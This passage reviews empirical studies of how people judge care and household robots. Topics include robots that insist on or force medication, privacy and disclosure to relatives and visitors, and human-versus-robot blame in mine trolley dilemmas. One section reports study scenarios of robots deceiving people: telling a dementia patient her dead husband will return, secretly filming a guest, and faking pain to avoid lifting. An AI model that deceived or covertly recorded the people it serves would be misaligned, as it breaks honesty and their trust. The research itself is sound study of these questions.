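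Vanderelst and Willems turned these answers into rules for a robot, such as always repeating the request and never restraining the patient. They argue that developers could use surveys in this way because people can read and debate the resulting rules, unlike the workings of a system trained on examples. However, agreement exceeded 75 per cent for only about half of the combinations of action and illness, and even 75 per cent agreement leaves about 55 of the 223 participants disagreeing. The survey alone therefore does not justify rules as absolute as "always" and "never".

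The effect of severity also has two possible explanations. The three most severe illnesses were acute schizophrenia, severe depression and severe Parkinson's disease, all of which can affect a person's thinking. Participants may have accepted more pressure because Annie had more to lose, or because they doubted that she could decide for herself. Testing an equally disabling physical illness that does not affect her thinking would help to separate these explanations.

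None of Annie's illnesses was fatal, so the survey also doesn't show what people would want if she refused a drug that was keeping her alive. The closest evidence comes from *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), in which Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants to compare how people judged end-of-life decisions by human and AI doctors. People approved less when an AI withdrew life support from a comatose patient than when a human did. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept life support on, and also when a conscious patient had asked to die.

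Higher stakes alone therefore do not make people as willing to trust a machine as a human, but the patient's own request might. These findings do not easily predict how people would judge a robot that forced a life-saving drug on someone. The robot would be keeping the patient alive, as in the cases where the AI did as well as the human, but it would also be overriding a refusal, as in the cases where the robot nurse did worse. People would probably approve of force more often if the drug were essential. An experiment could test whether they would still prefer a human to use force by varying how necessary the drug is and whether the patient can decide.

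### Insisting without force

Soares and colleagues changed the story to bring it closer to everyday care. Their patient lives at home and has a physical illness but no cognitive problems. She refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, who is again either a human nurse or a robot, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either respects the decision or says she does not accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine. The story ends there, without any physical force.

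The team recruited participants through social networks and acquaintances and analysed answers from 524 people, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese. Each participant read one of the eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). The ratings below run from 1 to 7 and combine those for the human and the robot.

| Rating | Respected the refusal | Put health first | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.08 |
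| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.25 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.02 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.01 |

Participants found it more acceptable to respect the patient's refusal and thought an agent who did so was much warmer, but they considered the agent who put health first more competent and trustworthy. Soares and colleagues see a dilemma for designers, since patients want all of these qualities in a nurse.

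Insisting on the medicine made Lena seem only slightly more competent and trustworthy, which makes the dilemma less severe. The difference in trustworthiness also depended on her explanation. When she described the benefits of the medicine, she scored 5.54 for trustworthiness if she insisted and 5.01 if she gave way. When she described the harm of not taking it, insisting made no difference to how trustworthy she seemed. A robot that respects refusals would therefore gain much more in warmth than it would lose in apparent competence.

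The study's measure of moral acceptance also partly measured warmth. Its 16 statements included that Lena was sympathetic and that she was nice, so anyone who found her cold would have given her a lower acceptance score. Even so, insisting on the medicine scored above the middle of the scale, which suggests that many people did not consider it seriously wrong.

Unlike Laakasuo and colleagues, Soares and colleagues found no sign that people judged the robot more harshly than the human for overriding the patient. They had expected harsher judgements of the robot, and their sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect as big as most of those in the Finnish team's experiments. The most likely reason for the difference in results is that the robot in Soares and colleagues' study never touched the patient. People may accept a robot that argues, and even one that says it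 won't accept a refusal, but object when it uses physical force. The answers about Annie fit this explanation, since people accepted repeated requests but rejected restraint.

The difference could also arise because Lena explained herself in every version of the newer story, whereas the care-home residents had complained that a robot could not give reasons. It could also arise because the participants came from different countries. To test whether force explains the difference, researchers would need to compare a robot that uses force with one that does not in the same experiment.

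### What patients, relatives and professionals want

In these stories, only the robot and the patient are involved, and one of them prevails. People with experience of care often look for a way to avoid that. For *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were older people, informal carers such as relatives and friends, and paid carers. They discussed four fictional people who live at home with a robot.

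- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves around. She ignores the robot's suggestions to walk to the window and has it fetch her drinks.
- Frank, 89, has one old friend with whom he talks about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but he feels too old to make new friends.
- Nina, 70, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since a stroke. Her robot withholds help until she says "please" and "thank you", which infuriates her.
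- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and once lay on the floor for hours. He also loses money at online poker. His daughters-in-law want the robot to report his falls and want someone to block the poker site, and he objects to both.

Participants mostly treated these as practical problems that the people involved could solve by talking. For example, one suggested that Frank try the forum before deciding, and another that Marie choose a time for her walking that didn't clash with her favourite television programme. These solutions respect the person's autonomy and still do something for their health, a combination that neither ending of a medication story allows.

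If talking failed, participants tended to put autonomy first, though some made exceptions for safety. Participants also gave less weight to the choices of someone who was losing their mental abilities, especially if a choice was risky or depended on a reluctant carer's help.

The three groups differed in how they wanted to reach agreement and when they would give up. Older people looked for a compromise, and usually thought the older person's wishes should prevail if there was none. Informal carers relied on persuasion, but accepted that they might eventually have to give in. Paid carers preferred to negotiate and were the least willing to concede, partly because they had to divide their time fairly between clients. One said that Louis should have to accept the fall alarm, because otherwise the carers could no longer support him at home.

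These were tendencies, and people did not always favour their own side. According to Jenkins and Draper, who analysed the same discussions, some paid carers suspected that Louis's family wanted to stop his gambling to protect their inheritance. Older people, by contrast, defended the family's interest because, as one put it, "the children are the ones who have to pick up the pieces". Some participants thought that decisions about Louis belonged to his sons, although his daughters-in-law did much of the caring. Many wanted a health professional to decide whether the family could take away his walking sticks.

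Participants doubted that a robot could persuade someone, and many assumed that a human would have to step in. Some liked the idea of a robot that never tired of giving reminders. Others worried that it could wear a person down until they complied, which would be coercion. A robot can also pressure someone by refusing to help. Participants feared that Marie might become dehydrated if her robot stopped bringing drinks to make her walk to the kitchen, so they wanted a limit on how long a robot could keep refusing her.

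Some participants tried to settle the conflicts by deciding what role the robot had. As a servant, it should do what Louis told it, but as part of the healthcare team, it should not help him gamble, because a nurse wouldn't suggest a game of poker. But Jenkins and Draper noticed that people switched between roles to suit their intuitions about each case. Assigning the robot a role can therefore express someone's view of what it should do, but it does little to resolve a disagreement.

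Focus groups can't show how common each view is, and most participants in these came from user panels of ACCOMPANY, the European project that was developing the robot. Draper and Sorell had already argued that autonomy should come first, and they searched the transcripts partly for the six values in their own framework. They did not show participants that framework, and they looked for answers that contradicted the themes they had found, which reduces the risk that they found what they expected to find.

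Another popular solution was an agreement made before the robot entered the home. A Dutch participant said of Marie, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house", and thought she should accept what it does. An agreement lets people set limits on the robot while they are calm and well, and it can make later pressure from the robot seem less like an intrusion.

An advance agreement does not remove the conflict if the person later changes their mind. Suppose Marie agrees in spring that the robot may keep reminding her to walk, but in autumn, when walking hurts more, she tells it to stop. If the agreement binds her, the robot overrides what she wants now, but if she can cancel it at any time, it gives the robot no authority when she refuses. Jenkins and Draper suggest letting older people decide in advance how carers may use the robot's information and reviewing those decisions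 at intervals. The same approach could work for reminders.

The agreement also has to be voluntary. One British participant thought Marie should pay some attention to the robot, but only on the assumption that nobody had told her to choose between it and a care home. Someone who signs because the alternative is leaving their home has not clearly consented to everything the robot might later do.

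## When may a robot pass on, withhold or falsify information?

Louis, the man in Draper and Sorell's focus groups who often falls, does not want his robot to tell his family about his falls. A robot that can notice them can also learn who visits him, how much he drinks and what he says on the telephone. Relatives, doctors or the police may have good reasons to want some of this information. The robot may then have to choose between Louis's privacy and someone else's safety, interests or right to know.

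*Confidant* (2022), which presents software to help robots decide what to share, gives the example of a robot called Misty that overhears a teenager, Barbara, saying on the phone that she will sneak out to a party before her parents get home. Later, her father, who thinks she may have stayed late at school, asks Misty whether it has seen her. If Misty repeats what it heard, Barbara may stop trusting it, but if it says it has no idea where she is, it deceives her father. Even if Misty politely refuses to answer, he would learn that there is something to find out.

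### Who learns what, from whom and why

Researchers who asked families about the home robot Haru used the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which explains why the same fact can be harmless in one conversation and a breach of privacy in another. According to the theory, sharing information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Whether it fits depends on the kind of information, whom it is about, who receives it and why the robot passes it on. Louis might let the robot tell his doctor about a fall so that she can adjust his medicine, but not let it tell an insurer that wants to raise his premium.

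The recipient also matters in experiments. In the four studies reported in *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot*, people's privacy judgements of a remotely operated robot depended heavily on whether its operator was a stranger or a confidante.

Another theory, communication privacy management, treats personal information as something people own. *Our business, not the robot's* explains that people who confide in someone make that person a co-owner, who should pass the information on only under rules they both accept. This is hard to apply to a household robot, which learns many things that nobody chose to tell it. Barbara never agreed any rules with Misty because she was talking to someone else. The same problem arises with visitors and other bystanders. The HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* page gives the example of care-home robots that let people look into shared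 rooms remotely, although residents may never have agreed to it.

Both theories are mainly about information. A doctoral thesis from Delft, *rethinking privacy in the age of social robots*, argues that this focus leads robot ethicists to overlook other harms to privacy, such as not being left alone. Studies of what robots disclose cannot detect that kind of harm.

### What a robot may tell a visitor

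In *What should a robot disclose about me?*, Dietrich, Krüger and Weisswange (2023) asked 155 members of an online panel what a robot should reveal about its owner. Participants watched an animated film about David, an older man who lives alone, and his talking robot, Natsu. Each then read 15 or 16 of 46 scenes. In every scene, somebody visits David, and Natsu knows something that could prompt the visitor to help him. The researchers varied the kind of information and whether the visitor was a relative, a friend or someone David hardly knew.

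Suppose David cannot find his heart tablets while a friend is visiting. Natsu could respond in four ways, and participants had to choose the most appropriate. The wording of the examples below is invented.

| Response | Example | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| States the information | "David can't find his heart tablets" | 21% |
| Speaks in general terms | "David is looking for something" | 44% |
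| Uses an expression or symbol | Shows a question mark on its screen | 18% |
| Discloses nothing | Stays silent | 17% |

In 83 per cent of choices, participants wanted the robot to reveal or hint at something, but they seldom wanted it to reveal everything. Some may have chosen the general statement just because it lay between the extremes, but 91 per cent of participants used at least three of the four responses.

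Participants were more willing to let Natsu share information with David's family than with other visitors, but made no significant distinction between his friends and people he hardly knew. They were also more open about his health than about his activities or emotions, even though they ranked health as the most sensitive topic when asked directly. Dietrich and colleagues suggest this may be because the robot had always learned about activities and emotions by watching David, whereas he had told it some other things himself. If so, people may judge a disclosure partly by whether the robot should have known the information.

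Participants also differed in their general attitude to the robot sharing information. The team classed 41 per cent as reluctant, 30 per cent as relaxed and 29 per cent as in between, so a robot with one fixed policy would suit many owners badly. Men and women did not differ significantly.

The study probably overstates how much people would let a robot reveal in general. Every disclosure was meant to help David, and the film showed him as happy to have the robot. David was also at home in every scene, but the four responses did not include Natsu asking him before saying anything to the visitor. One participant commented that the robot should always leave it to the owner to disclose.

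### Asking before sharing

Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, tested what happens when the robot asks. They showed 200 people four videos of a client, a human coach and a robot assistant, and told them to imagine being the client. In the videos, the client has already let the robot read an activity tracker. During the session, the robot tells the coach that the client went cycling or jogging, and that a raised heart rate on a "date night" might indicate intimate activity.

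The videos differed in whether the robot first told the client what it had inferred (transparency), whether it asked permission to share it (control), and whether it spoke up in the session or waited for the coach to ask (proactivity). Participants rated each robot from 1 to 7.

| Told the client what it had inferred | Asked permission | Spoke up unprompted | Respect for privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
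| No | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

The robots that asked permission scored about 1.6 points higher for privacy on average. Yet the client always agreed to share everything, so the coach heard about the date night in all four videos. Participants were therefore reacting to the request itself. In one video, the client gave permission without first hearing what the robot had inferred, and the privacy rating was still 4.17. A permission request can apparently reassure people even when they know too little to make a good decision.

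Nilgar and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency or proactivity, but this is weak evidence that they do not matter. The study used only four of the eight possible combinations, and any two videos with the same level of control differed in both transparency and proactivity. The 0.58-point gap between the two robots that asked permission narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people what the robot has inferred may well help once people can stop it from sharing.

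Ninety-nine participants wanted the robot to ask only beforehand, while they were alone with it, and 100 wanted it to ask both beforehand and during the session. Only one wanted it to ask just during the session. This makes sense, because refusing in front of the coach would reveal that they had something to hide.

No owner would want to approve every sentence, so a robot also needs to make some of these decisions itself. According to *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), people who watched videos of a robot using the Confidant software rated it more aware of privacy and more socially aware. The same paper describes an online experiment by Stapels and colleagues in which stricter privacy settings made people trust a robot more and feel more willing to confide in it. A cautious default could therefore give the robot more useful information, because its owner would hold less back.

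### Robots that tell on people

Asking permission is less straightforward when a child has the information and a parent owns the robot. In *Snitches Get Unplugged*, Levinson, Nippert-Eng and colleagues (2024) describe adolescents' privacy concerns about robots in the home as "relationally situated", meaning that these concerns depend on the relationships between the people involved.

Teenagers had similar worries about a non-robotic AI system that takes notes during medical appointments, according to *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025). They accepted it at a general check-up, but were uncomfortable with it when the conversation turned to mental health, sex or drugs. One feared that the doctor would share its notes with a parent. Teenagers who expect this may hide things from the doctor.

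Parents do not always want a robot to report on their children. In one scene in *Our business, not the robot’s*, a girl, Ellie, eats an extra cookie, and the six families had to decide whether the robot should tell her parents if they asked. One daughter thought it should. Her mother replied that "a robot doesn't need to tattle on you" and said she wanted to hear the truth from her daughter. Another mother called it the child's own business. Overall, the children approved of more of the robot's behaviour than their parents did, perhaps because they had thought less about who else might learn the information. All the families said the robot should not tell a toy company about a car that a child wanted.

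A robot that connects parents and children can start to feel like surveillance. In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), some families compared one to a security camera or baby monitor. The paper recommends letting parents and children negotiate what the robot shows, when and to whom, so that a parent can check in on a child without watching over them.

At work, the person asking for information may have less power than the person it would expose. Söderlund (2023), in *Service robots and artificial morality*, showed 347 people a video in which an employee asks an office robot what his manager has said about him and his project proposal. Each participant saw one of three endings, in which the robot refused to answer, repeated the manager's criticism or repeated the manager's praise. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants gave the robot an average of 6.68 when it refused,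 5.27 when it passed on criticism and 5.59 when it passed on praise.

Ratings did not differ significantly between praise and criticism, so participants seem to have disliked the disclosure itself, even when the employee would have been glad to hear it. However, the refusing robot also said that it would not be right to tell him and that he should speak to Stephen, so some of its higher score may have been for giving good advice. In all three versions, the robot had been storing everyone's conversations for six months and had just repeated the employee's own outburst about a copying machine. Because this never varied, the experiment cannot show how much people minded the eavesdropping.

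People may like a robot that objects to bad behaviour, provided it raises the matter only with the offender. On the blog of Hanken, a Finnish business school, Söderlund describes two other experiments with an office robot. In one, an employee watches pornography while claiming to prepare a presentation. In the other, he coughs all over a bowl of fruit. Viewers rated the robot more highly when it condemned him than when it failed to notice. This provides little evidence about whether people want robots to inform on colleagues, because the robot never reported him to anyone and viewers may have been impressed that it understood what he was doing.

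### When silence could be dangerous

The case for disclosing private information is much stronger when someone's life or safety is at risk. Söderlund suggests that people may welcome a disclosure that prevents serious harm, such as a terrorist attack, but his office experiment did not test this. The scenes with David and the coaching videos also did not involve a conflict between privacy and a serious danger to someone else.

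The closest evidence comes from Vanderelst and Willems's study of Annie, in which people were more willing to let the robot tell a doctor when the illness was more serious. By contrast, Li and colleagues' participants wanted a robot that had witnessed an accident to wait for its owner's instructions. That accident had already happened, so the robot's evidence could only help decide who was responsible. People may be more willing to give up privacy to prevent harm than to establish blame afterwards.

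Abuse at home is a harder case because the robot's owner may be the abuser. In the coaching videos, the rule that worked best was for the robot to ask its owner before contacting anyone. If the owner were hurting a child, that rule would let the owner stop the robot from getting help.

Children may also tell a robot things they would not tell an adult. Henkel, Baugus and colleagues (2019), in *User Expectations of Privacy in Robot Assisted Therapy*, questioned children after an interview about being bullied and found that they saw social robots as more socially protective than adults. If a child tells a robot about a bully, passing this on could end the bullying but could also teach the child never to confide in the robot again. To find out how children weigh these risks, researchers would need to ask them about a robot that reports what they say, preferably one that tells them so before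 they start.

In an emergency, the robot may not need to reveal much. If Louis has fallen after drinking, it could get help by saying "Please check on Louis now", without mentioning the drink. Participants most often chose this kind of general statement for Natsu, although nobody's life was at risk in that case. The robot might need to tell paramedics that Louis had been drinking, but it might not need to tell his daughters-in-law.

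### A comforting lie, a hidden camera and pretended pain

A robot can say or imply something false instead of withholding a fact. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) divided 498 people among three stories that show different ways of doing this.

- **A lie about the world.** Maria has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, and she cannot remember it. The robot says he will be home soon.
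- **A hidden ability.** Alex rents a holiday house in an area where there have been several robberies. A cleaning robot is working there, and Alex does not know that it is recording video.
- **A faked ability.** A shop robot with no feelings is helping a worker, Anita, to carry a couch. It says that it will be sore tomorrow. She is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her.

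The table below gives average ratings and, for the remaining rows, numbers of people.

| | Lie to Maria | Hidden camera | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Approval, from −100 to 100 | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Deceptiveness, from 0 to 100 | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 93 | 117 | 92 |
| Gave the most common justification | 64 (preventing harm) | 23 (safety or robberies) | 44 (bonding with co-workers) |
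| Called it unjustifiable | 10 | 58 | 38 |
| Said nobody else was deceptive | 132 | 32 | 123 |

People approved of the lie to Maria on average, but they disagreed widely. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 59.4, so a sizeable minority probably disapproved. The story ruled out most alternatives by stating that Maria would ask again if the robot ignored her, that the truth might be painful and that the robot could not consult her doctor every time. A carer might instead ask Maria to talk about her husband, which could comfort her without a lie. People might have approved less of the lie if the robot had been able to do that.

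The hidden camera was unpopular, but people may have objected to the recording rather than the deception. Many guests would also object to a robot that openly filmed them in a house they had rented. A fourth story with a visible camera would show how much each contributed to the disapproval.

Rosero and colleagues asked every participant how they would justify what the robot did, so someone could suggest a reason for the hidden camera and still think it was wrong. According to the press release published by Scimex, most participants called the camera unjustifiable and about half said the same of the pretended pain, but the actual figures are 58 of 161 for the camera and 38 of 166 for the pain. The press release is roughly right only if participants who neither gave one of the common justifications nor called the behaviour unjustifiable are excluded.

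Participants also said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. For the camera, 111 named the owner or manager of the house and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that people traced this deception to the designers. Thirty-six people named a programmer or developer for the lie to Maria, and 21 did for the pretended soreness. Participants did not necessarily blame the people they named, since someone might call the programmer deceptive for making the robot lie to Maria and still think the programmer did the right thing.

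Older people who had spent time with a real robot seemed less troubled by artificial emotion. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a long-term field study, researchers deliberately kept the robot's emotional behaviour mild. When asked, 21 per cent of participants said the robot was emotionally deceptive and 79 per cent said it was not. All of those who found it deceptive had a medium or high attachment to it. This result is hard to compare with the shop story, in which the robot complained of a physical sensation and Anita changed her plans because of it. People may not mind a robot that looks cheerful as long as it does not use its apparent feelings to avoid work.

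### Does it depend on who benefits?

People may accept a lie or disclosure when it serves the person it affects and reject it when it serves the robot's owner or maker, which would explain many of these results. Rosero and colleagues' participants considered the lie to Maria and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points, so they must have cared about more than the amount of deception. The lie spared Maria grief, while the camera mainly seemed to serve the owner of the house. The families' refusal to let a robot contact a toy company also fits this explanation, as does the general willingness to let Natsu get help for David.

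But some of the stories are hard to classify by who benefits. Several participants thought the camera might catch robbers, which would protect Alex as well as the house. The shop robot's complaint could have helped it bond with Anita, but it also left her looking for someone else to carry the couch. The stories differed in too many other ways to show that the beneficiary caused the difference in acceptance.

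Other results suggest that people care about permission and about who should share the information, as well as about who benefits. In the coaching videos, the robot shared the same information for the same purpose, yet people found this much more appropriate when it had asked permission first. Söderlund's participants rated the robot lower for passing on praise, even though the praise would have pleased the employee. The mother in the cookie scene would have learned something useful from the robot, but still wanted to hear it from her daughter.

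A better test would change only who benefits. The robot could tell Maria that her husband will be home soon, either to spare her grief or to stop her from bothering busy staff. For disclosures, researchers could also vary whether the person agreed or objected. The robot might report Louis's falls to a doctor who wants to treat him or to a company that wants to charge him more, with or without his agreement. If only the benefit matters, people should judge the report to the doctor the same way even if Louis objected.

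Permission works differently for lies, because a robot that asks Maria whether it may lie about her husband reveals the truth by asking. It would have to ask years earlier, while she could still understand the question, whether she would want comforting lies later. Her family could then follow her wishes instead of guessing, though she would be deciding for a future self whose needs she could not fully foresee.

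## Is a robot judged by the same standard as a person?

Nurses and other carers already have rules about comforting lies, patients' secrets and refused tablets. Designers can start from those rules if people expect the same conduct from a robot as from a person, but if they don't, a robot that perfectly imitated a good nurse might still upset its patients. The studies in earlier sections give mixed evidence. Participants in the iCub study gave the same ranking whether a robot or a human described the scenarios, but Finnish participants thought worse of a robot nurse than of a human one for forcing medicine on a patient.

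Researchers compare the standards directly by telling some people a story about a human and others the same story about a machine. They have most often used a story about a runaway train in a mine.

### The repairman and the repair robot

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first such comparison in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, using two online experiments with 316 people. In the scenario, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting a railway switch in a coal mine when a train approaches without brakes or steering. If the train carries on, it will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Switching it to a side rail would save them but kill a miner who is working there and cannot hear it coming.

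In the second experiment, participants learned what the repairman or robot had done, then said whether it was morally wrong and how much blame he or it deserved. The table gives the results as reported by Scheutz and Malle, in an early draft of *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*

| | Human switches the train | Human does nothing | Robot switches the train | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
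| Called it morally wrong | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Average blame, from 0 to 100 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |

Participants blamed the robot 17 points more than the human for letting four people die, but 20 points less for killing one person to save the four. The decision strongly affected how much they blamed the human, but changed their blame of the robot by only 11 points.

There is less evidence that people want a robot to act differently from a person. In the first experiment, 73.5 per cent of participants said switching the train would be permissible for the robot and 65.4 per cent said so for the human, a gap that could easily be chance among 127 people. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a version of the story, and 71.1 per cent called switching permissible for both the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people thought the robot should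 switch the train (78.7 per cent) than thought the repairman should (73.1 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and Xie did not ask about blame, but they cite thirteen studies, published by Malle and colleagues in 2025, in which people held humans and robots to similar norms but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.

### How large is the difference in blame?

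Scheutz and Malle ran a series of these studies with more than 3,000 American participants. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports that the interaction between the type of agent and its decision averaged d = 0.25. Cohen's d measures an effect in standard deviations. Blame ratings in these studies typically have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which makes the average interaction about 15 points on the 100-point scale. For example, people might blame the robot and the human equally for switching the train, but blame the robot 15 points more for doing nothing.

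The interaction in the table is 37 points (17 + 20), more than twice the later average. Effects often shrink like this after the first study, partly because researchers are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one.

An experiment needs about 500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of average size. Many of these experiments had fewer in the relevant groups, so some would have missed the effect even if it was real. Komatsu and colleagues found the effect again in a combined sample from Japan and the United States, though it was not significant among the Americans alone.

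### Excuses that only a human has

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from people being lenient towards humans rather than harsh towards robots. People can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to kill somebody, so they partly excuse a repairman who does nothing. They may find it harder to imagine why a robot would hold back.

A human's situation can also make a decision not to act look worse. In *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI deciding whether to launch or cancel a missile strike. The strike would prevent a terrorist attack but put a child's life at risk. According to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed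 the artificial agents about equally for either decision.

The pilot was under orders to launch, so he could say he was following them if he launched, but would be disobeying his superiors if he cancelled. Orders seem to make less difference to how people judge a machine. Malle and colleagues argue that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that can justify what it does.

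The results of both studies make sense if people blame someone less when they can find an excuse for the decision. The repairman has an excuse for doing nothing, and the pilot has one for launching. If people find neither excuse convincing for a machine, how much they blame it will depend less on what it decides. Researchers could test this by giving the repair robot a clear place in the mine's hierarchy, with a supervisor who has told it never to touch the switch while someone is on the side rail. If excuses explain the difference, people should blame this robot less for doing nothing than they blame a robot without such an order.

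*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 earlier experiments that led researchers to the view that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. Chen and Xie cite evidence that people pay more attention to a machine's intentions if they think it can plan and act. The difference may therefore shrink as robots become more capable.

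### People who refuse to blame a robot

Some participants think it makes no sense to blame a robot. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three more experiments with the mine story, in which the researchers read participants' explanations of their answers. Between 23 and 35.5 per cent of those who judged a machine rejected the idea of blaming it. Typical reasons in such studies are that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that the blame belongs to its programmers. Only 12 to 17 per cent objected to being asked whether the decision was wrong, perhaps because that question is about the act rather than the agent.

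Participants who rejected the robot as a target of blame often set the blame scale to zero, which lowers the robot's average blame rating. They may still think the robot acted terribly, so their zero does not mean the same as a zero from someone who thinks it did the right thing.

When these people were excluded, the interaction stayed the same in the first experiment and became slightly clearer in the third (the p-value fell from 0.08 to 0.06). But excluding them can change which decision seems to cause the difference between human and robot. In the first experiment, with everyone included, participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot 24 points less than the human for switching the train (24.0 against 47.9), and only 4 points more for doing nothing (31.4 against 27.8).

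Suppose that 35.5 per cent of the people judging the robot gave it zero because they thought no robot can deserve blame. The others would then have averaged about 37 for switching and 49 for doing nothing, which is 11 points less blame than the human got for switching and 21 points more for doing nothing. This overstates the change, since not everyone with that view gave the robot zero, but it shows that whether people blame robots more for doing nothing depends partly on whose answers researchers count. Komatsu and colleagues left out the participants who thought robots can't deserve blame, and found a difference between the robot and the human only for doing nothing.

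Leaving out participants who reject robots as targets of blame also weakens the random assignment. Researchers can identify these people only in the group that read about a robot. Similar people stay in the group that read about a human, so the two groups may no longer be alike. Malle and Scheutz reported results with and without these participants, so readers can see how much excluding them matters.

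### Should a machine be deciding at all?

People who won't blame a robot may also think it should not have been put in charge. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies. In the first six, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. In two of those six, people objected even when the decision turned out well.

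Bigman and Gray then briefly tried three ways of making such machines more acceptable. They limited the machine to giving advice, made it seem more capable of feeling, or made it seem more expert. Some showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

This seems to conflict with the mine studies, in which most participants readily judged the robot's decision, but the studies asked different questions. Someone can believe that the mine should never have put a robot in charge of the switch and also that, once it is there, the robot should save four people instead of one. Chen and Xie asked only about the decision. In an AI-assisted analysis of participants' responses, just 7.6 per cent of explanations about the robot mainly objected to robots making such choices.

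Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, argues that people do not have a general aversion to machines making moral decisions. If they did, he reasons, they would rate all of a machine's moral decisions lower than a human's, but they rated robot and human nurses about equally for respecting a patient's refusal. This shows that people do not always rate a decision lower because a machine made it, though they may still not want a machine to have the job.

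Sometimes the dislike does seem to affect how people see the decision. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people judged an AI's decision less moral than a human's, and blamed the AI more, whichever option it chose.

### When people remember the programmers

Chen and Xie told some participants that the company's engineers had programmed the repair robot. In that group, 61.8 per cent said it was permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 71.1 per cent of those who had read nothing about engineers. In another group, 62.9 per cent said it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to switch the train.

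The evidence for each of these drops on its own is borderline, with p-values between 0.027 and 0.053. The evidence is stronger when the groups are combined. About 62 per cent of people who read about the engineers approved, against 71 per cent of those who did not, and chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000. Most people in every group still approved of switching the train.

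Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming turns one tragic choice into a rule for every future case, which may trouble people more than the single choice does. People may also object to handing such a decision to a machine, and mentioning the engineers reminds them that somebody did so. Comparing the programmers with the repairman may be more useful to a designer than comparing the robot with the repairman, because every real robot has programmers. Programmers have months to think, so they cannot expect the sympathy people give to a repairman who has seconds.

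### What the robot looks like

Malle and Scheutz also tested whether appearance matters, using drawings of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, an AI built into a console and a human. In the first experiment, with 633 people, participants blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing than for switching the train, but blamed the other three more for switching. The text about the two robots was identical, so the drawings might explain the difference, but the direct comparison of the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

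A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the pattern, and participants blamed even the mechanical robot more for switching the train than for not switching it. Only about 240 of them were in the groups used to compare this robot with the human under the original wording, so the experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting an interaction of average size. The results of the third experiment, with 423 people, leaned towards the original pattern both with text alone and with a drawing of the mechanical robot. The paper gives a p-value of 0.031 for the text alone, but this matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. The p-value for the drawing was 0.08.

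Laakasuo studied the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost but not quite human. In his first study, 624 people each saw a photograph of a human or one of four robots. They then rated how moral that agent's decisions were in several dilemmas, including one in which the only way to stop a train is to push a person into its path.

People approved less of sacrificing someone when the agent was one of the two creepiest robots than when it was the human or a more pleasant-looking robot. When the agent refused to sacrifice anyone, people approved more of the creepy robots. Appearance mattered far less than the decision. Based on the study's figures, partial eta squared was at least 0.38 for the decision and about 0.02 for its interaction with appearance.

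Creepiness may not explain the effect either. One of the two robots looked almost human and the other looked very mechanical. The mechanical robot was less creepy, yet it accounted for most of the effect. When Laakasuo controlled for how creepy people found each agent, the effect was no longer significant for sacrifices but remained for refusals.

Laakasuo's second study showed computer-generated faces to 221 visitors to a Finnish library and found no effect of appearance. He thinks this is because the faces were not realistic enough to seem uncanny. But the decision also had no significant effect on the visitors' ratings, although it had made a very large difference in the first study, which used the same dilemmas. The pictures can hardly explain that, so the two groups probably differed in some other way.

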